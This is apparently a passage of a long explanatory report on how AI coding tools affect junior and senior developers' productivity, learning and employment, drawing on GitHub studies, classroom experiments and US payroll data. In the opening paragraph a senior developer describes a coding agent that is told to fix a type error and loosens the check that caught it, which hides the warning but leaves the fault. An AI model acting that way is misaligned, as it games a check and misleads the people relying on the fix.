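A senior developer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) described a typical trap involving type errors, which occur when a program receives one kind of data, such as text, where it expects another, such as a number. An agent told to fix the error may loosen the rule that caught it. This removes the warning but leaves the fault in the program, and a novice may accept the fix. The example is a senior's account of what juniors do and does not measure their behavior.

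Checking AI suggestions takes enough time for differences in speed to matter. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) cites a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which programmers spent 22.4 percent of their sessions verifying Copilot's suggestions. Checking twice as fast would save about 11 percent of the session, more than enough to account for the 6.2 percent on GitHub. But Mozannar and colleagues could not establish how programmers' experience affected how they handled suggestions.

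Other evidence suggests that experience gives limited protection. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51 percent of about 200 developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code from agents, and 55 percent had difficulty with large changes. Only 2 percent said that reviewing such code was generally not a challenge. Mali and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zare and Assal, in which using Copilot generally made no difference to how securely either novices or experienced developers wrote code. If experienced developers were much better at catching the tool's mistakes, Copilot should have affected the two groups differently.

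Beginners may also use AI for a different purpose. According to Mali and colleagues, a survey of 3,380 developers by Zakharov and colleagues found that experienced developers more often saw AI as a junior colleague, while less experienced ones mainly saw it as a teacher. Asking AI questions may improve a beginner's understanding without leading to more commits.

Another possible explanation for the returns gap is reviewers' bias against beginners. In an experiment in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), reviewers rated identical code as worse, less readable and less secure when it was presented as a junior developer's rather than a senior's. A label saying that AI had helped made no difference. On GitHub, such a bias could keep beginners' work out of other people's projects. However, beginners faced it before AI too, and comparing each developer with themselves over time cancels out any constant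 disadvantage. The bias could explain the returns gap only if it had grown along with AI use, and the experiment gives no sign of that.

### A vendor's survey that seems to disagree

Lehtinen-Vela's *Vibe Shift?* reports a July 2025 survey of 791 US developers by the cloud company Fastly. In it, 32 percent of senior developers (ten or more years of experience) said AI had written more than half of the code they shipped, compared with 13 percent of juniors (up to two years). On GitHub, by contrast, newcomers used more AI.

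Both results can be true, because the survey counts people above a threshold and the GitHub study takes an average. Suppose AI writes 37 percent of every junior's code, while three seniors in ten use it for 70 percent of theirs and the other seven for 10 percent. The seniors' average is 28 percent, below the juniors', yet 30 percent of seniors and no juniors use AI for more than half their code. Fastly also surveyed only professionals and asked only about code in use, while many newcomers on GitHub write code that is never put into use. By July 2025, agents were also spreading, and experienced developers may have adopted them faster.

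The survey fits the idea that experienced developers check AI code more. Just under 30 percent of seniors said editing AI code cancelled most of the time it saved, compared with 17 percent of juniors. Even so, 26 percent of seniors said AI made them a lot faster, compared with 13 percent of juniors. Seniors may notice more of the faults or give AI harder work.

Fastly published the survey as marketing and did not report how many people were in each group. All the answers are developers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong, as they were in METR's 2025 trial.

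### What the GitHub study leaves out

The study covers only open-source Python projects. The researchers point out that AI's 29 percent share is close to what Microsoft and Amazon have reported for their own code, but both companies sell AI tools and have reason to report high numbers. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI adds $23 billion to $38 billion a year to the US economy if all programming gains as much as Python does, but only $4 billion to $6 billion if only Python gains.

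Commits are also a rough measure of output, because they don't show whether the code works or how long it will last. The researchers leave code quality to later work. Students in a course with six assignments will make about six assignments' worth of commits, however quickly AI helps them finish. If many newcomers on GitHub are students, AI could save them a lot of time without increasing their commits.

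Years on GitHub are an equally rough measure of experience. Experienced developers who joined late would be counted as beginners, making the two groups look more alike, so the true gap in returns could be larger than the study found.

Errors in measuring AI use have the opposite effect, at least for beginners. In the 2025 version, the researchers estimated a developer's AI share at a given time from eight functions. Even with a perfect classifier, someone who used AI for 29 percent of their functions could easily have one or four AI-written functions among the eight, giving an estimate of 13 or 50 percent. The method then partly compares quarters in which AI use did not really differ, which pulls the estimated gain towards zero. The gain rose when the researchers averaged over more functions, so they regard their estimates as lower bounds. A beginner who writes few functions may need months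 to produce eight, so beginners' quarterly estimates are probably less reliable, which could explain part of the gap in returns.

The data also end in December 2024, before coding agents became common. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) traced about 300,000 GitHub commits to five AI coding tools and found that such commits rose sharply from mid-2025. Agents might help beginners most because they correct some of their own errors, but they also produce much larger changes, which are harder to check.

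### Why trials found larger gains for beginners

Experiments have often found the opposite, that less experienced developers gain more. In an early one by Peng and colleagues, summarised in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), developers with Copilot finished a JavaScript task 55.8 percent faster than those without, and the less experienced gained more. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports on AI coding tools in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*. They cite five in which juniors seem to benefit more, although one of these, METR's 2025 trial, included no beginners. Results for seniors in the reviewed papers range from a loss to gains that only seniors had.

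The results are closer in size than they look. Peng and colleagues measured a task on which people could use AI throughout, whereas AI wrote 29 percent of the code on GitHub. When Daniotti and colleagues scaled the results of several experiments down to 29 percent AI use, the gains were between 6.0 and 15.7 percent. The 6.2 percent gain for experienced developers is near the bottom of that range, so the results differ mainly for beginners.

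| Study | Basis for "experienced" | AI tool | Measure | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Programming experience | Autocomplete | Time on one set task | Less experienced |
| Cui and colleagues, Microsoft trial | Time at the company | Autocomplete | Pull requests | Newer staff, but could be chance |
| METR, 2025 trial | All were experienced | Mostly chat and agents in an editor | Time on real tasks | Nobody, experienced developers lost time |
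| Demirer and colleagues | Earlier activity, not experience | Autocomplete and agents | Commits | Less active, in percentage terms |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Years on GitHub | Any that writes functions | Commits | Experienced |

In an experiment, the researcher chooses a small task and states it clearly. In a company, a manager assigns the work and colleagues review it. A beginner on GitHub often decides alone what to build and whether the AI's code is right. AI may help juniors most when someone else makes these judgements, as Ana's senior colleague does for her but nobody does for Ben.

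The way a study measures gains can change its results. Someone who finishes an exercise in half the time and then stops for the day shows a large gain in an experiment but none in a count of commits. In the 2025 version of the GitHub study, the researchers added one to every commit count because their formula can't handle zero, which can hide gains among people who commit little. A rise from 2 commits to 3, which is 50 percent, then counts as a rise from 3 to 4, or 33 percent, while a rise from 100 to 150 still counts as almost 50 percent. Demirer and colleagues instead compared each developer's commits with that developer's own earlier average, which may be one reason they found the largest percentage gains among the least active. Wittig and colleagues classed 71 percent of results based on people's perceptions as positive, compared with 55 percent of those based on objective measures.

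The developers in the Peng and Microsoft studies had only autocomplete. Daniotti and colleagues mostly captured code that a chatbot had written whole, because in the 2025 version they counted only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80 percent of the lines. Such code takes more skill to check than autocomplete suggestions.

Microsoft's junior developers had passed a hiring process, so most could probably judge a short piece of code, while newcomers to GitHub include students and hobbyists who can't yet do so.

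Familiarity with the code may matter as much as experience. METR's developers lost time using AI on projects they had worked on for years, where they needed little help. The experienced developers on GitHub gained partly by moving into libraries they had not used before. Some of Microsoft's newer staff were experienced developers learning an unfamiliar system. All three results fit the idea that AI helps most when a skilled person works on something new. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, also links larger gains to new projects, but for inexperienced developers.

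That last point means the levelling view could still be right. Microsoft's trial also showed larger gains for people in junior jobs. The difference could be due to chance, but time at the company can't explain it. To separate the effects of skill and familiarity, researchers would have to give beginners and experienced developers the same agents and randomly assign both groups to familiar and unfamiliar code.

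## What beginners learn when AI writes the code

Experienced developers may gain more from AI because they catch its mistakes. Developers usually learn to do that by writing code, breaking it and finding out why it broke, and beginners who let AI write their code skip much of that practice. Several teams have run experiments to measure what people learn when AI writes the code. The experiments cover only learning, which is one step between getting access to AI and getting promoted, and few follow anyone for longer than a week.

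### Learning a library with and without an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks in Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. They had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints a line every second while other functions run, and then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. They were told to work as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which saw their code and would write the full solution on request. Everyone could search the web.

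Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they could read Trio code, find errors in it and explain the ideas behind it.

The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67. The raw difference in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

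The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which test the skill people need to check AI-written code. The researchers think the programmers without AI learned more because they got stuck more. They hit a median of three errors during the tasks, against one in the AI group, and fixing some of those errors requires understanding how Trio works.

In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI users were clearly faster, partly because people without AI lost time on ordinary Python syntax. The researchers added syntax hints for the main study, and most of the time saving disappeared.

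Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but over half had been coding for seven years or more and only four for three years or less, though they were new to Trio. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but four people are too few to show much about beginners.

### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

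| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
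| Kept asking it to find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged 69 percent, about the same as the programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged 33 percent. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the score.

This doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose their own approach. Strong programmers may prefer to ask about concepts, and without AI they might have scored well above 67 percent. But differences in talent can't easily explain why the AI group as a whole did worse, since the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

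### Students who scored higher and remembered less

Participants in a University of New South Wales experiment were much closer to beginners. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports results for 55 students who were taking, or had just finished, their first programming course. They had half an hour to complete three short functions in C. One group used ChatGPT with GPT-4.5, and the other used Google with its AI features switched off. Afterwards the students answered ten questions from memory about the tasks and their own solutions, and did so again two days later.

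| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Average time spent | 16 min | 24 min |
| Memory test straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Memory test after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Could not recall any line of their code after 48 hours | 41% | 4% |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had learned less to begin with. They may have spent too little time on the material. On the hardest task, they averaged 6 minutes and the other group averaged 11, and three ChatGPT users finished in under a minute. The researchers can't separate the effect of spending less time from the effect of thinking less.

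The test also favours people who wrote the code themselves, because some questions are about details of their own solutions. A student who forgot those details could still be able to write the next program, but the researchers didn't test that. In an earlier experiment they cite, AI raised the coding scores of novices learning Python without significantly changing what they remembered, either immediately or a week later.

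Of the 29 ChatGPT users, 15 pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check it. The 12-point gap in memory is therefore an average across both groups.

### When an agent edits the code

Both experiments used chatbots, whereas *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent. In that study, 54 computing students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers then asked each student twelve questions about their own code and had them add features to the game without the agent.

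The agent users built more accurate games in less time than the chatbot users but scored much lower on the questions. When they had to extend the game, the agent users did only slightly better, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the code each student started from.

All the students had taken a quiz on web programming beforehand. Chatbot users who knew more built better games. Nearly all the agent users built good games, so a teacher or employer who saw only those games could not have told the strong programmers from the weak ones, but the agent users who knew more understood their code better.

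The seven agent users who approved changes file by file answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for the six who accepted changes by typing their next request. The file-by-file reviewers also knew more at the start, but they still scored below the chatbot users' average. Students in the agent group rated their understanding lower but preferred the agent.

Working developers report similar changes. In the survey by Mali and colleagues, developers said that with AI they less often step through code with a debugger (a tool that runs a program one line at a time), read documentation or talk problems over with peers. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. These are impressions, not measurements, but juniors pick up tacit knowledge partly through the activities these developers say they do less.

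### When AI helps people learn

Results from other subjects are mixed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted GPT-4 raised maths practice scores by 48 percent, but students who had used it scored 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI than students who had never had it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems. When researchers removed the AI without warning, the people who had been using it did worse on the next three problems and were more likely to skip them.

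*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found instead that AI helped students learn. The study gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test immediately afterwards, students who could use AI scored 7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56 percent. A week later they were still 4 points ahead, though that could be chance.

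Both groups in that experiment worked for about the same time, but the AI users spent less of it writing and more reading. In New South Wales, the ChatGPT users stopped when their code worked. The essay task also differs from programming because a student can learn about gene editing without drafting the paragraphs, while a beginner learns to program largely by writing code. Chen and Jiang (2025), in *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities*, had 24 undergraduates solve programming tasks with ChatGPT. Letting it write whole solutions raised their scores, with the largest gains among beginners, but did not consistently add to their knowledge.

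### Getting better at using AI

Using AI tools also takes skill. Several of the New South Wales students lost marks because they hadn't given ChatGPT the full instructions or the starter code.

In March 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. They may have brought easier tasks, so the company also compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, which reduced the difference to about 3 points. When it also controlled for country, model and type of use, the difference was about 4 points. Longer-term users went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand it whole tasks.

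The difference could come from practice, but it could also arise even if nobody had learned anything. Suppose ten people sign up, and five succeed in 70 percent of their conversations and five in 50 percent, for an average of 60 percent. If three of the less successful users give up, the average for the remaining seven is 4 points higher, at 64 percent. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and also that people who signed up early may have been more technical from the start. Comparing people on the same tasks doesn't remove either problem.

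So the 3 or 4 points are best read as a rough upper limit on what these users learned from experience, unless Claude, which judged whether each conversation had succeeded, got the outcomes wrong. To measure learning directly, the company would have to follow the same people from their first week, including those who quit. The comparison also covers all kinds of work, and a user with six months on Claude may have been programming for one year or twenty.

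### The double bind

Beginners without AI tools miss the chance to practise with them, but relying on the tools may keep beginners from ever building the programming skill needed to check the output. Ben's small allowance makes it harder for him to get that practice. Ana has all the tools she wants, but her deadline makes it tempting to approve whatever the agent writes.

Beginners who go without AI tools may find it harder to get job interviews. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,725 people with hiring experience in Britain and the United States compared invented CVs. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points. These choices may not match real hiring, and the jobs included office and creative work as well as technical roles.

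Programming skill helps people use AI. Thorgeirsson and Weidmann (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had 100 students build software by describing what they wanted, without editing any code. Students who had done better in computer science produced better results, even after the researchers allowed for general cognitive ability. Students who wrote well also produced better results.

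People who already have skill may also learn more from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant. Afterward, the senior lawyers' unaided work had improved, but the junior lawyers' had not.

A beginner who must neglect one skill for a while therefore probably loses less by neglecting the AI tool. A small token allowance also lasts longer with the habits that went with good quiz scores, such as asking about concepts, because a conceptual question uses far fewer tokens than an agent session. But this won't give Ben practice in directing and checking an agent on a long task.

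### Tools and teaching that help

The best-tested remedy is to stop the AI from simply giving learners the answer. Contractor and Reyes reviewed six experiments that steered some learners towards hints, explanations or their own notes while others used the same AI tool freely. In four of the six, the steered learners did better on later tests, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). Students who used Bastani and colleagues' version of GPT-4, which gave hints designed by teachers, scored 0.18 higher, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile.

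*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 54 programming learners and three versions of an assistant. One answered anything, one refused to give complete solutions, and one refused them too but let learners run and debug code inside the tool. Learners with the third version gained most, whether their starting scores were high or low. This fits Shen and Tamkin's idea that people learn from fixing their own errors. However, each group had fewer than 20 people, and the researchers were testing their own product.

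AI tutors built to guide learners don't always work. One of the six experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, by Bassner and colleagues, found no detectable difference in knowledge gained between such a tutor and ordinary ChatGPT. Strict tutors can also annoy students so much that they avoid them. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), 132 beginners tried four AI teaching assistants, and the least popular was one that answered with guiding questions and could see all of a student's work. One New South Wales student asked ChatGPT for hints instead of solutions, went round in circles and ran out of time on the second of the three tasks.

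Teachers can show students how to ask AI for help. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared four lessons in an introductory programming course. The shortest was a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor. In the longest, which took about 37 minutes, students built up their own prompts and got automatic feedback. The researchers scored prompts on criteria such as whether they told the AI what the student already knew and what not to reveal.

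Among the 431 students who completed every stage, the reminder raised the average prompt score by 8 points, and the longest lesson raised it by 51, from 23 to 74 percent. Six weeks later, the gains had shrunk to 6 and 24 points. Exam results did not differ significantly between the four groups, whose averages ranged from 67 to 71 percent. Every group had received some advice, so the trial can't show how students with none would have done. It does show that better prompts, as the researchers scored them, don't quickly lead to better programming.

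At the University of Manchester, junior research software engineers never take on a project alone. Senior colleagues review their code, including code that AI wrote, and explain the faults, the group's head, Adrian Harwood, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*. Harwood calls this teaching juniors "how to police the tool". It is similar to the help Ana gets and may be the best answer to the double bind, but the evidence is one manager's account rather than a trial. Shen and Tamkin list a comparison of AI help and human help among the experiments still to do.

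### Which programming skills will still matter

The results of all these learning experiments matter only if the skills they test are worth having. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of their quiz partly because they expect that skill to matter less as AI writes more of the code. If agents become reliable enough, debugging could matter less too. A low score on a Trio quiz would then matter little, just as poor mental arithmetic matters little to an accountant with a spreadsheet.

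The experiments can't settle what beginners learn when AI writes the code, because they used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chatbots do, because users have less to think about. An hour-long task also can't show whether people catch up later, when they have to fix a real project that breaks.

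*AI tools widen gap in junior software engineers' skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey of 1,059 junior and 510 senior developers by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company. Of the juniors, 85 percent said AI had improved their understanding of software development, but only 16 percent of the seniors believed that juniors fully understood the AI-written code they submitted. These are opinions, and the two groups answered different questions, so both could be right. Nearly a quarter of the juniors said they felt least confident writing code from scratch without AI, and only 5 percent thought that being able to do so was critical to getting hired.

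## Employment of young developers in US payroll records

Junior developers can learn from senior colleagues only once a company hires them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the payroll records of millions of US workers to examine whether employment has fallen among young people in jobs that AI could do. The three Stanford economists first published the paper in August 2025 and updated it that November and again in August 2026. It covers hiring and, in part, pay, but it can't show which beginners had AI tools because payroll records don't contain that information.

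### How the payroll study works

ADP runs payroll for US employers with more than 26 million workers in total. The sample is a fixed set of firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. Using a fixed set keeps ADP's gains and losses of customers from being mistaken for changes in employment. But it leaves out firms that opened or closed in those years, so a beginner who joined a new startup doesn't appear. It also contains few firms with under ten staff.

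ADP assigns each job title to an occupation. To measure each occupation's exposure to AI, the researchers use scores by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate how susceptible its tasks are to automation by language models. They rank the occupations by score and split them into five equal groups. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants, receptionists, customer service workers and chief executives, while the least exposed includes plumbers, cleaners and construction labourers. A high score means that AI could do or speed up many of the tasks, but it doesn't mean that the worker is easy to replace.

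The researchers divide workers into six age bands, starting with 22 to 25, and track employment in each from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

### What the 19 percent means

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the three least exposed groups. From these figures, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the least exposed groups.

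Suppose the exposed group and the other group each started with 100 young workers and now have 89 and 110. Headcount in the exposed group has fallen by 11 percent, but it is 19 percent below the other group's (21 / 110). The shortfall would be about the same if the exposed group had stayed at 100 and the other had grown to 123, although no jobs would have disappeared. So if employers hire more health aides, the shortfall can widen without any change in the number of young developers.

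The exposed occupations employed about 57 percent of 22-to-25-year-old workers in 2022. Growth in other occupations offset most of the jobs this age group lost in the exposed ones, so its total employment fell by only 2 percent. Employment grew in every older age band. Among workers aged 35 to 49, it rose by about 10 percent even in the exposed occupations, so experienced workers show no comparable gap.

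The study's main estimate of the employment shortfall rose from 13 percent in August 2025 to 16 percent in November and 19 percent in August 2026, but the three figures are not directly comparable because the method changed. The first two came from comparisons within firms, which the researchers have since moved to an appendix. By the simpler method they use now, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four points in about a year.

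Stanford and ADP also publish a monthly dashboard based on a slightly different set of firms. In June 2026, according to ADP Research, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was 4.3 percent lower than a year before in highly exposed jobs and flat in the least exposed jobs. Those changes would widen a 15 percent gap between the two groups to 19 percent, so the latest widening seems to come from losses in the exposed jobs rather than growth elsewhere. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that the decline was smaller in July, at 3 percent, but that it was the 34th month in a row with a year-over-year decline.

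### Software developers

In July 2025 the firms in the sample employed 20 percent fewer software developers aged 22 to 25 than at the peak in late 2022, according to ADP Research. Employment of customer service workers of the same age had fallen by nearly 11 percent. The number of developers aged 26 to 30 had hardly changed, and the number of older developers had grown. In January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still put the fall for the youngest developers at 20 percent, using data through September 2025.

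That 20 percent is a fall in headcount, so it is not comparable with the 19 percent shortfall. If the comparison occupations had grown by 10 percent, a 20 percent fall would be a 27 percent shortfall relative to them.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October 2026 dashboard update shows large declines in employment among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth in older groups. Employment of developers in their late twenties was flat in mid-2025 but now seems to be falling.

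AI is unlikely to be the only cause of the drop in employment among young developers. ADP Research found that the United States already employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than in January 2018, and in early 2024 most AI coding tools were still autocomplete and chat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the drop to a mix of factors.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

The researchers count a hire when a worker appears at a firm after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from one. To get annual rates, they divide each twelve-month total by the headcount a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so the gap opened because employers hired fewer of them.

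A small drop in hiring is enough to reduce the number of young developers. If a company has 20 developers aged 22 to 25 and five of them leave or turn 26 each year, hiring four instead of five leaves it with 19. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers had not started to age out of this group faster.

Some evidence points to layoffs as well as hiring. The researchers cite a study of California unemployment claims in which Hyman and colleagues found signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

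Pay has changed much less than employment. Starting salaries for young workers showed no clear link with exposure to AI, which fits the Danish finding that chatbot use left earnings unchanged. For a while, young developers' pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' pay, possibly because firms had cut back on hiring their lowest-paid engineers. However, the records cover only base salary, and many developers also receive bonuses or shares.

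### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI affects beginners more than their senior colleagues because it replaces codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge. To test this, they had a language model score 7,514 job titles, based on their descriptions, from 1 to 10 for reliance on each kind of knowledge. Among the youngest workers, employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while among older workers it grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

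Software development requires both codified and tacit knowledge. The researchers told the model to treat programming as codified, since people can learn its syntax and logic from documentation, and to treat solving unfamiliar problems and weighing trade-offs as tacit. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. If AI can write a standard function, the graduate's main contribution loses value, while a senior developer's judgement about whether to accept the function becomes more valuable. Beginners acquire that judgement mainly on the job, but employers are filling entry-level jobs less often.

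The evidence linking codified knowledge to slow employment growth is suggestive at best. The link is no longer statistically significant when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, because formal education and codified knowledge largely overlap. The link between tacit knowledge and employment growth for experienced workers remains significant in that comparison.

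Anthropic sorts Claude conversations into automation, in which the user hands over a task, and augmentation, in which the user works through it with Claude. Occupations with one standard deviation more automation had about 10 percentage points less employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25, 4 points less among those aged 26 to 30, and almost no difference among those over 50. Augmentation was associated with slightly more growth for workers over 40 and had no clear link with employment of young workers. Anthropic counts asking Claude to explain something, a beginner's best way of learning with AI, as augmentation. But these results are averages for whole occupations, so they can't show that a junior developer who asks for explanations has a safer job.

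### The dispute over the cause

Interest rates, remote work and other changes affected young workers in the same years as AI. The table shows how far employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for some of these changes. It uses the smaller set of firms that ADP has served since 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, in points | Standard error |
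|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages firms from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap also kept growing after rates peaked and began to fall. But their measure of sensitivity relies on data from before 2020, mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, and doesn't separate young workers from old.

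Overhiring during the pandemic may explain much of the fall in employment among young developers, because technology companies recruited heavily and then cut back. It can't explain most of the wider gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations. The most exposed group gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that fall returned the two groups to roughly their old relative position by November 2022, but a correction doesn't explain the other 17. In the larger set of firms, excluding computer occupations barely changes the gap, from 19.3 to 19.0 points, and excluding technology companies reduces it to 16.6.

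The researchers acknowledge that exposed jobs were already declining before ChatGPT and that AI probably didn't cause all of the early decline. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they reported that once they controlled for changes affecting whole firms, the gap became statistically significant only in 2024. That timing fits an AI effect better than a break in late 2022 would, because few companies could have reorganised their hiring within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

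Remote work could also hurt beginners, who learn less when their colleagues are at home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that AI exposure no longer explained the falling share of juniors among new hires once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same formula to the ADP data and found that the link with AI exposure held and the link with remote work disappeared. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and defined juniors by the seniority of the role, whereas Brynjolfsson's team used age. The question remains open, and the two effects may be hard to separate in any data because firms that took up remote work were also more likely to adopt AI later.

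Education is the most serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the gap. The pandemic disrupted schooling, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. In the larger set of firms, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. If graduates are struggling because their schooling suffered, the smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI. If they are struggling because AI can do what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the ends of a range.

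The researchers also point out that in occupations with few college graduates, young workers in jobs more exposed to AI still did worse than those in less exposed ones, which poor college preparation can't explain. But no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so they can't compare software development with a manual job done mostly by graduates.

### Weaker results in other data

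ADP's customers are not a random sample of US employers. From 2022 to 2024, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. For professional, information and financial firms, which include much of the software industry, the gap is similar in both sources, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. The sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing better than others. The 19 percent may therefore be too high for the economy as a whole, but the pattern looks more solid in the industries where developers tend to work.

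The evidence from comparisons within firms has also weakened. These compare more exposed jobs with less exposed jobs at the same company in the same month, so a bad year for the company can't produce the gap. In August 2025 the estimate for the most exposed fifth, which includes software developers, was −11.7 log points, a unit close to a percentage for small changes. After improving how they match job titles to occupations, the researchers reran the same method on data to June 2026 and got −5.3, which could be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at −12.8.

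### Studies that find little or no effect

Several teams have found no sign that AI is reducing employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists the Budget Lab at Yale, which found little relationship between AI exposure and total US employment, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found no overall effect. Johnston and Makridis, using data through 2024, found that employment grew in exposed sectors.

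These results don't contradict the payroll study, which also found no widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the dashboard's sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in exposed occupations. These young workers in exposed occupations were therefore about 4 percent of all workers. An 11 percent fall in their employment would lower total employment by less than half a percent, which a study of all workers could easily miss.

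Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a monthly government survey in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They found that unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.

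In contrast, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among new graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Both findings can be true. If one graduate in five had a highly exposed major, a 5-point fall for that group would be only a 1-point fall for all graduates, which is hard to detect in a survey. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed and wouldn't lower the average pay of developers in the ADP records, so beginners could be losing income even though pay within each occupation looks stable.

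### Firms that adopt AI

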